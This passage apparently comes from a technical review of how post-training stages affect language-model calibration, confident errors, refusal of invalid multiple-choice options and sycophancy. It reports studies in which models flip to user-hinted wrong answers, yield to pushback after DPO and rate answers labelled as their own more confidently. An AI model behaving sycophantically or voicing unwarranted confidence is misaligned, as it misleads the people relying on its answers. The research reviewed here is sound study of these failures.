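Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) attribute the damage to calibration to SFT in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on either Alpaca, whose 52,000 instructions and responses came from an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. They cut the datasets to the same size when comparing them. Full fine-tuning on Alpaca damaged calibration most. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one pass, but its calibration deteriorated quickly in later passes. This would be expected if repeated passes teach a model to recognise individual examples.

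They suggest that Alpaca does more harm because its examples are so alike, having been generated from only 175 human-written tasks. Alpaca's responses did form tighter clusters when plotted, but the datasets differ in other ways, including who wrote the answers.

They then trained the Alpaca model with PPO for three passes, using responses ranked by GPT-4, and found no significant further loss of calibration. This is weak evidence that RLHF does not harm calibration. The PPO run used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA had kept calibration almost constant between passes in the same team's SFT experiments, often within about 0.001, and may have done the same during PPO. The starting model was also the one whose calibration SFT had damaged most, and a better calibrated model might have lost more.

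The study by Xiao and colleagues has a different weakness: they chose models with notably poor calibration. They excluded the official post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, partly because its developers published no clear checkpoint for each stage and partly because it was already fairly well calibrated in their tests. Their ECE figures of 0.142 to 0.201 before repair therefore can't be taken as typical of post-trained models.

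That choice doesn't explain the whole effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues chose models for which both versions were available, and calibration worsened in all six. One was the official Llama 3.1 8B, whose ECE rose from 0.066 to 0.167 with the chat template. The two teams used different questions and prompts, and Xiao and colleagues told Llama models to reply with only a letter, so both descriptions of this model could be accurate. The selection of models probably affects how much calibration worsens more than whether it worsens.

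### Confident errors at each stage

Measuring one lineage after every training stage gives a better answer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for Tulu 3 8B in *The Alignment Paradox*, but with 22,267 short-answer factual questions instead of multiple-choice questions. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

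| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% |

The number of confident errors grew almost 14-fold, but the number of confident correct answers also grew almost fourfold, so a fairer measure is the proportion of confident answers that were wrong. That proportion roughly tripled. SFT doubled it, DPO raised it by nearly half, and RLVR raised it slightly more. The answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so changes in length can't explain the trend.

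The proportions don't translate directly into calibration errors. A three-token answer with each token at the 95% threshold has a total probability of only 86%, so an error rate slightly above 5% would be acceptable. The table does show that, in this lineage, high confidence became a less reliable sign of a correct answer after SFT and again after DPO. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding about SFT and casts doubt on their finding that RLHF has no further effect, although the preference method here was DPO rather than RLHF.

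It also leaves the option letters untested, and the type of SFT data clearly matters for them. Zhu and colleagues found that SFT on general instructions made letter probabilities less reliable, while Xiao and colleagues found that SFT on questions with answer keys made them reliable again. If an SFT mixture includes many questions with answer keys, they could therefore offset some of the damage from its chat data.

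Huang and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the weights from that of the chat template, as in the comparison on MMLU. They concluded that the weights matter more, but their counts are less clear. Mistral 7B made 63 confident errors as a base model, 864 after post-training with a bare prompt, and 1,630 with its template. Llama 3 8B made 18, 108 and 637, so most of its increase came with the template. The format may matter much more when a model has to write an answer than when it only has to pick a letter.

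Their tables are not fully consistent either. One table lists 1,366 confident errors for Mistral 7B Instruct and lower accuracy than its base model, while others list 1,630 errors and higher accuracy. The exact multiples are therefore uncertain, but the increase in confident errors is large in every version.

### What happens when DPO continues

Since the DPO loss has no finite optimum when the labels are unanimous, longer training should make the model more confident. Huang and colleagues tested this by training Mistral 7B Instruct with DPO for ten passes over the data and asking it the same short-answer questions during training. They compared ordinary DPO with a version that caps the margin, using a lower cap when the reference model is less certain. Once a pair reaches the cap, it stops contributing to the gradient.

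| Measure | Pass 1 | Pass 8 | Pass 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident errors, ordinary DPO | 1,630 | 2,409 | 2,137 |
| Confident errors, capped DPO | 1,591 | 1,559 | 1,480 |
| ECE, ordinary DPO | 0.282 | 0.391 | 0.410 |
| ECE, capped DPO | 0.279 | 0.332 | 0.363 |
| Accuracy, ordinary DPO | 47.6% | 43.8% | 42.9% |
| Accuracy, capped DPO | 47.6% | 47.6% | 47.6% |

With ordinary DPO, confident errors rose by almost half over eight passes and then fell, while the ECE kept rising. The ECE rose partly because accuracy dropped, since a model that makes more mistakes at the same confidence is worse calibrated. With the cap, confident errors fell slightly and accuracy held steady, but the ECE still rose from 0.279 to 0.363. The cap thus prevented many of the most confident mistakes, but the model still became more overconfident overall.

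After one pass, the two versions were almost the same. Unlimited growth of the margin is therefore a danger of prolonged DPO, but it poorly explains the overconfidence that a short run produces. Mistral 7B Instruct already had 1,615 confident errors before this training began.

### Confidence stated in words

A model can also say how sure it is. Tian and colleagues asked chat models for an answer and the probability that it was correct, and compared that probability with a confidence estimated from ten sampled answers. Another version asked for four guesses with a probability for each and used the most probable guess. They tested trivia questions (TriviaQA), science questions (SciQ) and questions designed to elicit common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and a language model judged whether each answer was right. The table gives the ECE.

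| Model and source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, sampled answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, stated with one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, stated with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, sampled answers | 0.151 | 0.266 | 0.405 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, stated with one guess | 0.071 | 0.196 | 0.386 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, stated with four guesses | 0.069 | 0.105 | 0.231 |

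Stated confidence was better calibrated in every comparison here, and asking for several guesses usually helped further. Asking the model to reason first did not improve the calibration of its stated confidence.

Llama's stated confidence was closer to its overall accuracy, giving it a better ECE, but on two of the tests it was worse at identifying which answers to trust. Tian and colleagues measured this by how much accuracy improves when a model skips the questions it is least sure of, on a scale where 1 is best. On SciQ, Llama scored 0.707 with sampled answers and 0.648 with stated confidence from four guesses. GPT-4's scores were nearly the same, at 0.820 and 0.815.

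Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got much worse results from stated percentages on MMLU. With the chat template, Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.513 from its stated percentages, compared with 0.167 from its letter probabilities. But they asked about each of the four options separately, so three quarters of the answers the model rated were wrong, and a model that gives high percentages to any plausible answer does badly on such a test. Tian and colleagues asked only about answers the model had chosen itself.

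Confidence also depended on who appeared to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each option either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had chosen it, or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely the option was to be correct. Averaged across the six post-trained models, confidence was higher for options in the assistant's turn, by 18 points when the model gave a percentage and by 27 points when it chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 11 and 22 points.

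The four confidences for a question should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, their sum averaged between 198% and 315% for the assistant's answers and between 135% and 243% for the user's. Presenting the answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining, but doesn't remove it.

They call this an ownership bias. The wording alone could have some effect, since the question about percentages referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. The model also hadn't chosen most of the answers placed in its turn, so the experiment measures its reaction to an answer labelled as its own, which is not quite the same as confidence in an answer it has just worked out.

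Preference training could encourage confident language more directly. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Leng and colleagues reported in 2024 that reward models used for PPO often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are correct. If a reply that says "I am certain" scores higher than a hedged reply with the same answer, PPO makes the certain wording more likely, including on questions the model gets wrong.

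This mechanism explains overconfident wording better than it explains overconfidence in the choice of answer letter, because preference pairs that differ only in tone don't directly train that choice. Raters told to reward humility, as InstructGPT's were, could also have the opposite effect.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that this makes guessing the best strategy. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Even a blind guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average. If developers train models to do well on such tests, they train them to answer whenever there is any chance of being right.

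Kalai and colleagues propose making confident mistakes cost more than "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right is then worth

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. A model trained on this score has a reason to abstain below that level.

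This scoring rule still doesn't reward a model for reporting its confidence accurately. Once the model answers, its score is the same whether its stated confidence is 76% or 99%, and putting all the probability on the most likely letter is still the best policy. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), does reward accurate confidence. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 if the stated probability is 70%, and 0.29 if it is 99%.

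## Tests with no valid option or with changed instructions

A penalty for wrong answers matters most when every listed option is wrong, because the only good response is to choose none of them. Ordinary tests don't include such questions, so researchers make them by deleting the right answer. Other researchers keep the options and change their labels or the instruction. These experiments don't change the model's weights, so researchers can see what a training stage did only by running them on checkpoints from before and after it.

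### Sums with two wrong options

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models sums such as 59 + 63 with two wrong answers, such as 117 and 123, and told them to "respond solely with A or B". The standard prompt gave no further guidance. An easy version said that the answer might not be among the options, and a hard version said that the model must choose exactly one. They gave credit to replies that said neither option was right or gave the true answer, here 122. In a control test, one of the two options was correct.

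| Model | Training | Easy | Standard | Hard | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math 7B | base | 100% | 99% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2-Math 7B | RLHF | 53% | 16% | 16% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | base | 99% | 92% | 94.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | instruction-tuned | 30% | 12% | 42.5% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | RLHF | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | base | 90.9% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
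| Qwen2.5 14B | RLHF | 88.2% | 39% | 55.5% | 95.5% |

Qwen2-Math's score fell from 99% to 16% in the standard condition, but there is no result for an intermediate checkpoint, so SFT alone could have caused the drop, rather than preference training. In DeepSeekMath, the only family with all three stages, the score fell sharply after instruction tuning and recovered completely after RLHF, so preference training doesn't always make models worse at rejecting bad options. The label RLHF may also cover training closer to RLVR, which would encourage a mathematics model to write the true sum regardless of the options.

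Góral and colleagues also tested 400 MMLU questions. DeepSeekMath again improved between instruction tuning and RLHF. The Qwen2-Math base model again beat its tuned version, but the Qwen2.5 14B base model did not. On 200 medical questions, where a wrong answer could be dangerous, the models they tested rejected the options about as rarely as they did on sums.

### Obedience and text continuation

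A low score isn't necessarily a fault. The instruction "respond solely with A or B" rules out the reply "122", so a model that answers A has done what it was told. When Góral and colleagues removed that instruction in a further experiment, the standard score rose from 9.1% to 83.6% and the hard score from 0% to 95.5%. Most of the failures in that experiment therefore came from the restriction, not from an inability to do the sum or notice that the correct answer was missing.

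Other results also suggest that the models chose invalid options out of obedience. GPT-4o scored 0% on the standard sums, yet it refused 88% of 50 standard questions whose options were unsafe or plainly wrong, such as mixing bleach with ammonia. It could therefore break the format when following it might hurt someone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.1% on the standard sums and 99% on the easy ones, which added a single sentence of warning. When the options for a sum were unrelated nouns, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku always picked one, though they are unlikely to have mistaken a noun for the answer.

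The base models' high scores are ambiguous too. The true sum earns credit in every test, including the control test, where it is accepted in place of the correct letter. A program that ignored the options and added the numbers would therefore score 100% in every column. A base model may do much the same, since the sum is a natural continuation after "Answer:".

In one reply to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the Qwen2-Math base model wrote that the answer, 122, was not among the options. It then posed and answered new questions, starting with 100 − 27, as if continuing a worksheet instead of replying to a user. Its tuned version may have lost the ability to detect the missing answer, or it may only have learned to follow the requested format. Counting explicit rejections separately from correct sums would help distinguish between these explanations.

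### Size, wording and reasoning

Góral and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at rejecting wrong options. In the Llama 3.1 family, the 8B, 70B and 405B models had standard scores of 0%, 60% and 42.5%, and hard scores of 0%, 50% and 91.5%. The smallest model did worst on both, but the 405B model's results are strange because it rejected the options more often when told that it had to choose one.

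Sensitivity to wording may explain this. Across six phrasings of "respond solely with A or B", the 405B model averaged 80.2%, nearly twice its score with the original phrase. The Qwen2-Math base model dropped from 98% to 82.3%, and Claude 3 Haiku stayed below 1%. Because rewording one sentence can move a score by almost 40 points, the 41-point fall in Qwen2.5 14B is less certain, but the falls of 80 points or more in Qwen2-Math and DeepSeekMath are probably real.

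Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the scores greatly, but it didn't always help. For example, Claude 3 Haiku worked out that 59 + 63 is 122 and then answered "B. 123".

### The same test on people

Góral and colleagues also gave 50 people a quiz of 30 sums, three of which had no correct option. Participants could type any answer into a text box. They averaged 26.5 out of 27 on the ordinary sums, but 14 failed to spot any of the three trick questions.

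The reported average of 2.02 trick questions spotted can't be right. Fourteen people spotted none and 15 spotted two, so even if the other 21 spotted all three, the average would be only 1.86. The claim that over 80% of participants struggled is also doubtful. It seems to count everyone except the eight people with perfect scores on the whole quiz, so a single mistake would qualify as struggling. The safer figure is the 28% of participants who accepted a wrong option on every trick question.

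Góral and colleagues suspect that people who label preference data have the same habit and pass it on to models. In a sample of 50 mathematical conversations from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, they found that over 40% of the preferred replies were wrong. In one pair, the annotator preferred a reply that gives the square root of 9 as 3.16 over one that gives 3. That label is clearly wrong, but annotators have to prefer one reply even when both are wrong, so a wrong preferred reply isn't always the annotator's mistake. The researchers did not train a model on such data to test whether the habit transfers.

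### Missing answers in 2026 models

Newer tests remove the ambiguity about obedience by explicitly allowing the model to abstain. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the right answer from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions and let models reply "ABSTAIN". They told the models that a correct answer earned 4 points, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining scored 0. To exclude questions that a model couldn't do, they looked only at those it had answered correctly in all three attempts with the right option present. The table shows how often models still chose a wrong option on these questions, depending on what the prompt said about abstaining.

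| Model | Allowed by the scoring rule | "If you are unsure" | "If none of the given choices is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

With the clearest instruction, which was to abstain, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option in 10.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.4%. Obedience can't explain these answers.

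The size of the penalty made almost no difference to how often GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option. It did so in 13.1% of cases with a penalty of 0.5, 12.8% with a penalty of 1 and 13.2% with a penalty of 2. Under this scoring, a model should abstain when its best option's chance of being right is below 11% with a penalty of 0.5, 20% with a penalty of 1 and 33% with a penalty of 2. One would expect such similar rates if the model was usually either sure that no option was right or convinced that one of them had to be.

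Two of GPT-5-mini's replies fit the second description. In one, it correctly calculated a sum as about 1.582, which was not an option, and chose 1.618 as the closest. In the other, it calculated the answer as 3, then concluded that the question must have been intended as a better-known problem whose answer is 6. A student who suspects a misprint might do the same, but these prompts said what to do if no option was correct.

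Flawed questions may account for some of the remaining errors. Kim and Jung had already excluded 119 questions with wrong answer keys or a second defensible option, which alone lowered Claude Sonnet 5's error rate from 23.0% to 19.4%. They also ran GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might help, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose a wrong option in 13.6% of cases when it reasoned first and 69.5% when told not to explain.

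Models' responses also depend on how the prompt lets them say that no option is correct. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) removed correct answers from reading comprehension questions and compared three formats. The first listed "none of these" as an option. The second only mentioned in the instruction that the model could answer "none". The third also used an instruction, but gave five questions about a passage one shared list of options, with two of the five answers missing. The table shows how often models answered a question whose answer was missing.

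| Model | Listed option | Instruction only | Shared list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.3% | 12.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.2% | 30.0% | 69.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.0% | 57.2% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 52.2% | 77.7% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.7% | 97.5% | 99.8% |

All 11 models did best with the listed option, but ten of them then rejected more questions that did have an answer. Most models ran with their reasoning mode off, and Eltahir and colleagues didn't limit the results to questions that a model could answer, so some of these errors come from misreading the passage.

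Small models can fail even when "None of the Above" is an option. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 7B chose it on only 3.2% of the questions where it was correct, and usually picked a well-known name instead. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found that models answering questions about videos almost never indicated that the right answer was missing unless the prompt raised the possibility. The paper suggests that extensive training on multiple-choice tasks is the cause. That fits training data such as FLAN's, where the right answer was always listed, but these studies didn't compare checkpoints trained with and without unanswerable questions.

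"None of the above" has a different meaning when a question has no right answer. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), leading models asked to recommend policies chose this option in 12 of 64 responses about escalation and 28 of 72 on other subjects. Human coders could match most of the models' proposed alternatives to an option already on the list. The models were mainly combining options or adding conditions, so choosing "none" rarely meant rejecting every option.

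### Unfamiliar wordings and labels

Changing the instruction can also lower a model's accuracy when the right answer is among the options. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2023) compared instructions that models had seen during fine-tuning with new ones written by graduate students. The new wordings lowered average accuracy by 2.2 to 5.6 points, depending on the model. The drop on MMLU was much smaller, at 0.5 points for Flan-T5 11B, probably because the students' multiple-choice instructions resembled those in the training data.

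On seven other tasks, Flan-T5 11B did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar one for the right task. The wrong instructions asked for the same form of output, so the model may have used them mainly as a cue to the answer format. This agrees with Kung and Peng's finding that much of the early benefit of instruction tuning comes from learning the format.

In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) kept the questions the same and changed the option labels. They told 20 instruction-tuned models to reply with just the letter, number or Roman numeral of the correct option, and accepted only exact matches.

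| Labels | Accuracy on MMLU | Replies with a permitted label, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 42.2% | 51.2% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 63.1% | 98.8% |
| I, II, III, IV | 32.6% | 44.1% |

The models had the same knowledge in each case, so the differences come from how they replied. Many answered lettered questions with a number. Accepting numbers as well as letters would raise the share of usable replies from 51% to about 78% on average, and from 15% to 91% for Llama 3.1 8B. A model that wrote "2" for option B may have chosen correctly, but it got no credit. It did fail to follow the instruction, but that failure is poor evidence about the choice itself. A first-token reading restricted to the letters would have hidden the failure. The problem was far from universal, and Qwen2.5 32B scored between 78.7% and 79.9% with all three kinds of label.

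Lim and Lim compared five of the models with their base versions on MMLU-Pro, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Tuning raised average accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons but narrowed the gap between labels in only five. They conclude that the preference for certain labels comes from pretraining and that instruction tuning does not remove it. The evidence is thin because it covers only five models, all compressed to 4-bit weights.

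Removing the instruction lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 10.8 points with Roman numerals, 5.7 with letters and 1.9 with numbers, although the drop for letters wasn't statistically significant. Exact matching may again explain part of the drop, since a reply such as "A. Bladder" counts as wrong even though it is reasonable when the model isn't told to give only the label.

In another test, Lim and Lim kept the instruction and the labels but deleted the text of every option. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, the models averaged 23.3% with number labels and 13.9% with letter labels. They treat this as a failure to carry out a simple instruction. However, a model that replied that the options were blank would fail this test, while Góral and colleagues would give it credit for the same kind of reply. Whether a training stage improves a model on such questions therefore depends on which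 behaviour the developer wanted.

### Instructions to choose a wrong answer

SFT data nearly always pair a question with its correct answer, which could make answering correctly a habit that is hard to override. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) collects instructions that go against such habits, such as answering only from a text that contradicts known facts. Farajidizaji and Raina applied the idea to multiple-choice questions by telling Qwen3.5 models to select an incorrect option. The table shows how often the models gave the correct answer anyway, counting only questions they had answered correctly under a normal instruction.

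| Model size | RACE-Middle | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 95.7% | 79.8% | 70.6% |
| 2B | 98.0% | 92.1% | 83.6% |
| 4B | 80.7% | 36.1% | 30.8% |
| 9B | 25.1% | 20.1% | 15.7% |
| 27B | 4.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

The two smallest models scored far above the 25% expected from random picking, so they were still answering the question, while the largest almost always avoided the right option. The 9B model scored 25.1% on RACE-Middle, a reading test, which is about the same as random picking. Wording mattered most for the mid-sized models, with a standard deviation of 28 points across three phrasings for the 4B model on ARC-Challenge.

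The test was hard on small models because a model has to work out the right answer before it can avoid it, and Farajidizaji and Raina turned reasoning off and read only the probabilities of the four letters for the first token. They also tested only post-trained models, so the results don't show whether SFT created the habit or preference training weakened it.

Larger models followed the instructions more often here, whereas in the experiments with two wrong sums the larger Llama models were more likely to ignore the requested format. Size therefore doesn't consistently make a model more or less compliant. It may instead help a model take account of both the right answer and the request, although there are exceptions. When Farajidizaji and Raina asked for twice the answer to a set of arithmetic problems, the 27B model gave the ordinary, undoubled answer 17.7% of the time, compared with 5.2%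 for the 9B model.

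## Measurements of hints and task preferences inside the model

A prompt can also contain a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C. The decoy and certainty effects come from the options themselves, but such a hint adds no relevant information about the options. Two 2026 studies compare the answers and internal computations of base models with those of their post-trained versions. One adds misleading hints to exam questions, and the other asks models to predict a coin flip that decides which of two tasks a user will request. Both trace the behaviour they find to post-training. The evidence is stronger in the coin-flip study, because most of the base models in the hint study seem to have barely answered the questions.

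### Activations, directions and the logit lens

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers.

A direction is a list of numbers the same length as an activation. Multiplying the two number by number and adding up the results gives a score for how far the activation points in that direction. If high scores go with some behaviour, researchers can use the direction as a probe to predict that behaviour. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations, or subtracting one, while it runs. A probe may pick up information that has no effect on the answer, so only steering tests whether the direction influences the answer.

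The logit lens takes the model's final step, which normally turns the last layer's activations into logits, and applies it to an earlier layer's activations, skipping the layers in between. This gives a rough estimate of which next token is most likely at that layer, because the earlier layers were trained to supply input to later layers, not to the final step.

### Seven misleading cues

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested base and post-trained models from five families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It took seven cues from a benchmark that Chua, Rees and colleagues built to test GPT-3.5 in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). One cue measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In the 2024 study,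 a user's suggestion made GPT-3.5 choose the suggested wrong option 23 percentage points more often, and the question "Are you sure?" made it change half of its correct answers.

The table describes the cues. Its last two columns, calculated from the published counts, show how often two post-trained models switched to the hinted wrong answer. They cover only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue and, with the cue, answered either the same way or with the hinted answer.

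| Cue | What the prompt adds | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | The user believes a wrong option is right | 34% | 13% |
| Post hoc | A wrong answer appears as the model's own earlier reply | 73% | 28% |
| Distractor fact | Trivia about a wrong option, such as its first letter | 15% | 14% |
| Distractor argument | Reasoning in favour of a wrong option | 56% | 67% |
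| Wrong example | A worked example with an incorrect answer | 53% | 12% |
| Squares | A black square marks the right answers in the examples, then a wrong option | 60% | 27% |
| Hindsight | Examples judge bets by how they turned out | 55% | 36% |

The questions came from MMLU, HellaSwag and two other tests, plus a set about bets for the last cue. Gupta and colleagues asked for a single letter and read the answer from the first token. They ran every question with and without its cue, and counted the pair as flipped if adding the cue changed the answer from the correct letter to the hinted one, and as resisted if the model was correct both times. Pairs in which the cue moved the answer to a third letter belong to neither group.

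| Family | Base: flipped | Base: resisted | Post-trained: flipped | Post-trained: resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 3,162 | 5,953 | 6,733 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 3,925 | 5,222 | 11,236 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 1,342 | 5,626 | 5,664 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | 3,427 | 7,146 | 3,900 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | 4,668 | 3,677 | 11,906 |

In four model families, the base model almost never followed a cue, while the post-trained model did so thousands of times. Gupta and colleagues conclude that post-training largely shapes how susceptible models are to cues, and treat Qwen as an exception.

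### Whether the base models could answer at all

A model can flip a correct answer only if it gave one first, and the pair counts allow a rough check on how often each model did. Post-trained Gemma has 16,458 pairs in the table, so every model must have received at least that many. The Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo base models have between 9% and 24% of that number, which is no better than blind guessing. Qwen's base model has 62%.

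The base models' true accuracy could be somewhat higher, because the table leaves out pairs that moved to a third letter. Gupta and colleagues report that the OLMo base model flipped on 5.3% of the questions it answered correctly without a cue. If that rate is based on the 280 flips, the model gave about 5,300 correct answers, an accuracy of at most 32%.

On the questions about bets, four base models from four different developers each had 0 flipped pairs and 81 resisted ones. At least on these questions, the four models probably all gave the same letter every time. A model that does this is right whenever the key matches that letter, and no cue changes its answer, so four models repeating the same letter would produce identical counts.

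Qwen's base model was the only one that could clearly answer the questions, and also the only one that often followed the cues. Its post-trained version followed them less, and flips fell from 54% to 24% of the pairs in the table. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers used instruct models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, which may explain why the base model behaves like a post-trained one. But the results from the other four families may show only that a model has to learn to answer before a cue can change its answer.

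The same problem affects their comparison of training stages. In OLMo 2, the flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT, but SFT also teaches the model to reply with a letter.

### A direction for each cue

To find where a cue acts, Gupta and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt that contained the cue, just before the answer. For each cue and dataset, they calculated

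direction = (average activation when flipped − average when resisted) / length of that difference

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for flipped pairs and (1, 1) for resisted ones. The difference is (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. A new activation of (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 along this direction, which is closer to the flipped average of 3 than to the resisted average of 1. The real directions are computed from the joined activations of all layers, so each has 131,072 numbers for Llama.

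A direction might fit only the dataset it was calculated from, so the team calculated it from all but one of the datasets for a cue and tested it on the one left out. They measured how often a flipped pair scored higher than a resisted pair, where chance is 0.5. The post-trained models averaged 0.69 to 0.82, and all 116 tests beat the average for random directions. The results barely changed when the team balanced the answer letters, so the direction doesn't just reflect a preference for one letter.

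Subtracting the direction from the activations restored the correct answer in 7.4% of flipped pairs for Llama and 20.1% for Qwen, with the other families in between. Subtracting a random direction of the same strength restored less than 5%. The direction therefore influences the answer, but most flipped answers stayed flipped. Subtracting it also made some correct answers wrong. In Mistral, it restored the correct answer in 13.2% of flipped pairs but lost it in 9.6% of resisted pairs, which is roughly 740 answers gained and 540 lost based on the totals in the table.

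The model's activations also show differences that don't appear in its answers. The "suggested answer" and "post hoc" cues both anchor the model to a wrong option, but their directions in Llama are partly opposed, with a cosine similarity of −0.25 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). Four of the cues have closely related directions in Qwen, with similarities from 0.72 to 0.85, but mostly unrelated directions in Llama.

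*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) reports a similar contrast for three proposed kinds of sycophancy. A classifier given only the text told them apart 57.8% of the time, but the activations separated them perfectly from layer 14 onward. Activations also reflect differences between the situations in the prompts, so perfect separation doesn't by itself prove that the model uses three mechanisms. The paper also reports that the three kinds rely on different attention circuits, which is more direct evidence of separate mechanisms.

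### Traces of the cues in base models

The base models answer poorly, but their activations can be useful because a model that always gives the same letter still processes the hint. Gupta and colleagues gave each base model the prompts on which its post-trained version had either changed its answer or resisted the hint, and looked for a direction in the base model's activations that separated the two groups. Models may change their answers more readily on harder questions, so the team repeated the test without the hints and took the difference between the results.

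For the suggested answer, the base models other than Qwen scored 0.70 with the cue and 0.54 without it. For five other cues, they averaged 0.54 with the cue and 0.52 without it. These base models therefore showed a trace of the explicit suggestion but little of the other cues. Post-trained models scored 0.83 on the suggested answer and 0.73 on the other five cues.

The probe results support the claim about post-training better than the flip counts do, but the test was harder for the base models. A probe on a post-trained model predicts that model's own answers, while a probe on a base model has to predict the post-trained model's answers. A base model could represent a cue clearly and still fail this test if its representation doesn't match what later made the post-trained model switch answers.

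All these measurements were taken at the end of the prompt, in models that answer immediately. That may be too early for models that reason first. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that probes on the prompt predicted with only 55% to 68% accuracy whether a reasoning model would give in to the user's wrong suggestion. Accuracy rose by 8 to 18 points during the reasoning. In a small pilot with written reasoning, Gupta and colleagues found a much weaker direction that was largely unrelated to the original one.

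### Giving in to pushback after DPO

Another test avoids the problem of unanswered questions by starting from correct answers. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) chose 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in their study answered correctly. They then challenged each answer with a second user message in one of 11 forms, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. Earlier studies had traced sycophancy to post-training as a whole, and Blank and colleagues wanted to know which stage was responsible.

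In Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the share of correct answers that became wrong rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, and stayed about the same after RLVR. The preference data contain almost nothing that resembles the test. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 of those.

The cause seems to be which models wrote the responses. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gives in to pushback 22.5 times as often. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, but swapping the preferred and rejected responses lowered the rate to 0.6%. This may follow from the DPO formula. If one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is the logarithm of how many times likelier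 the first model is than the second to write a given reply. That reward favours everything the first model does more often, including habits that never appear in the data. Across 15 newly trained models, the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in how often the trained models gave in.

DPO doesn't always have this effect. Tülu 3 8B's developers had GPT choose between responses from a varied pool of models, and the model's rate fell slightly at the DPO stage. The rate more than doubled when Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from the two Qwen models.

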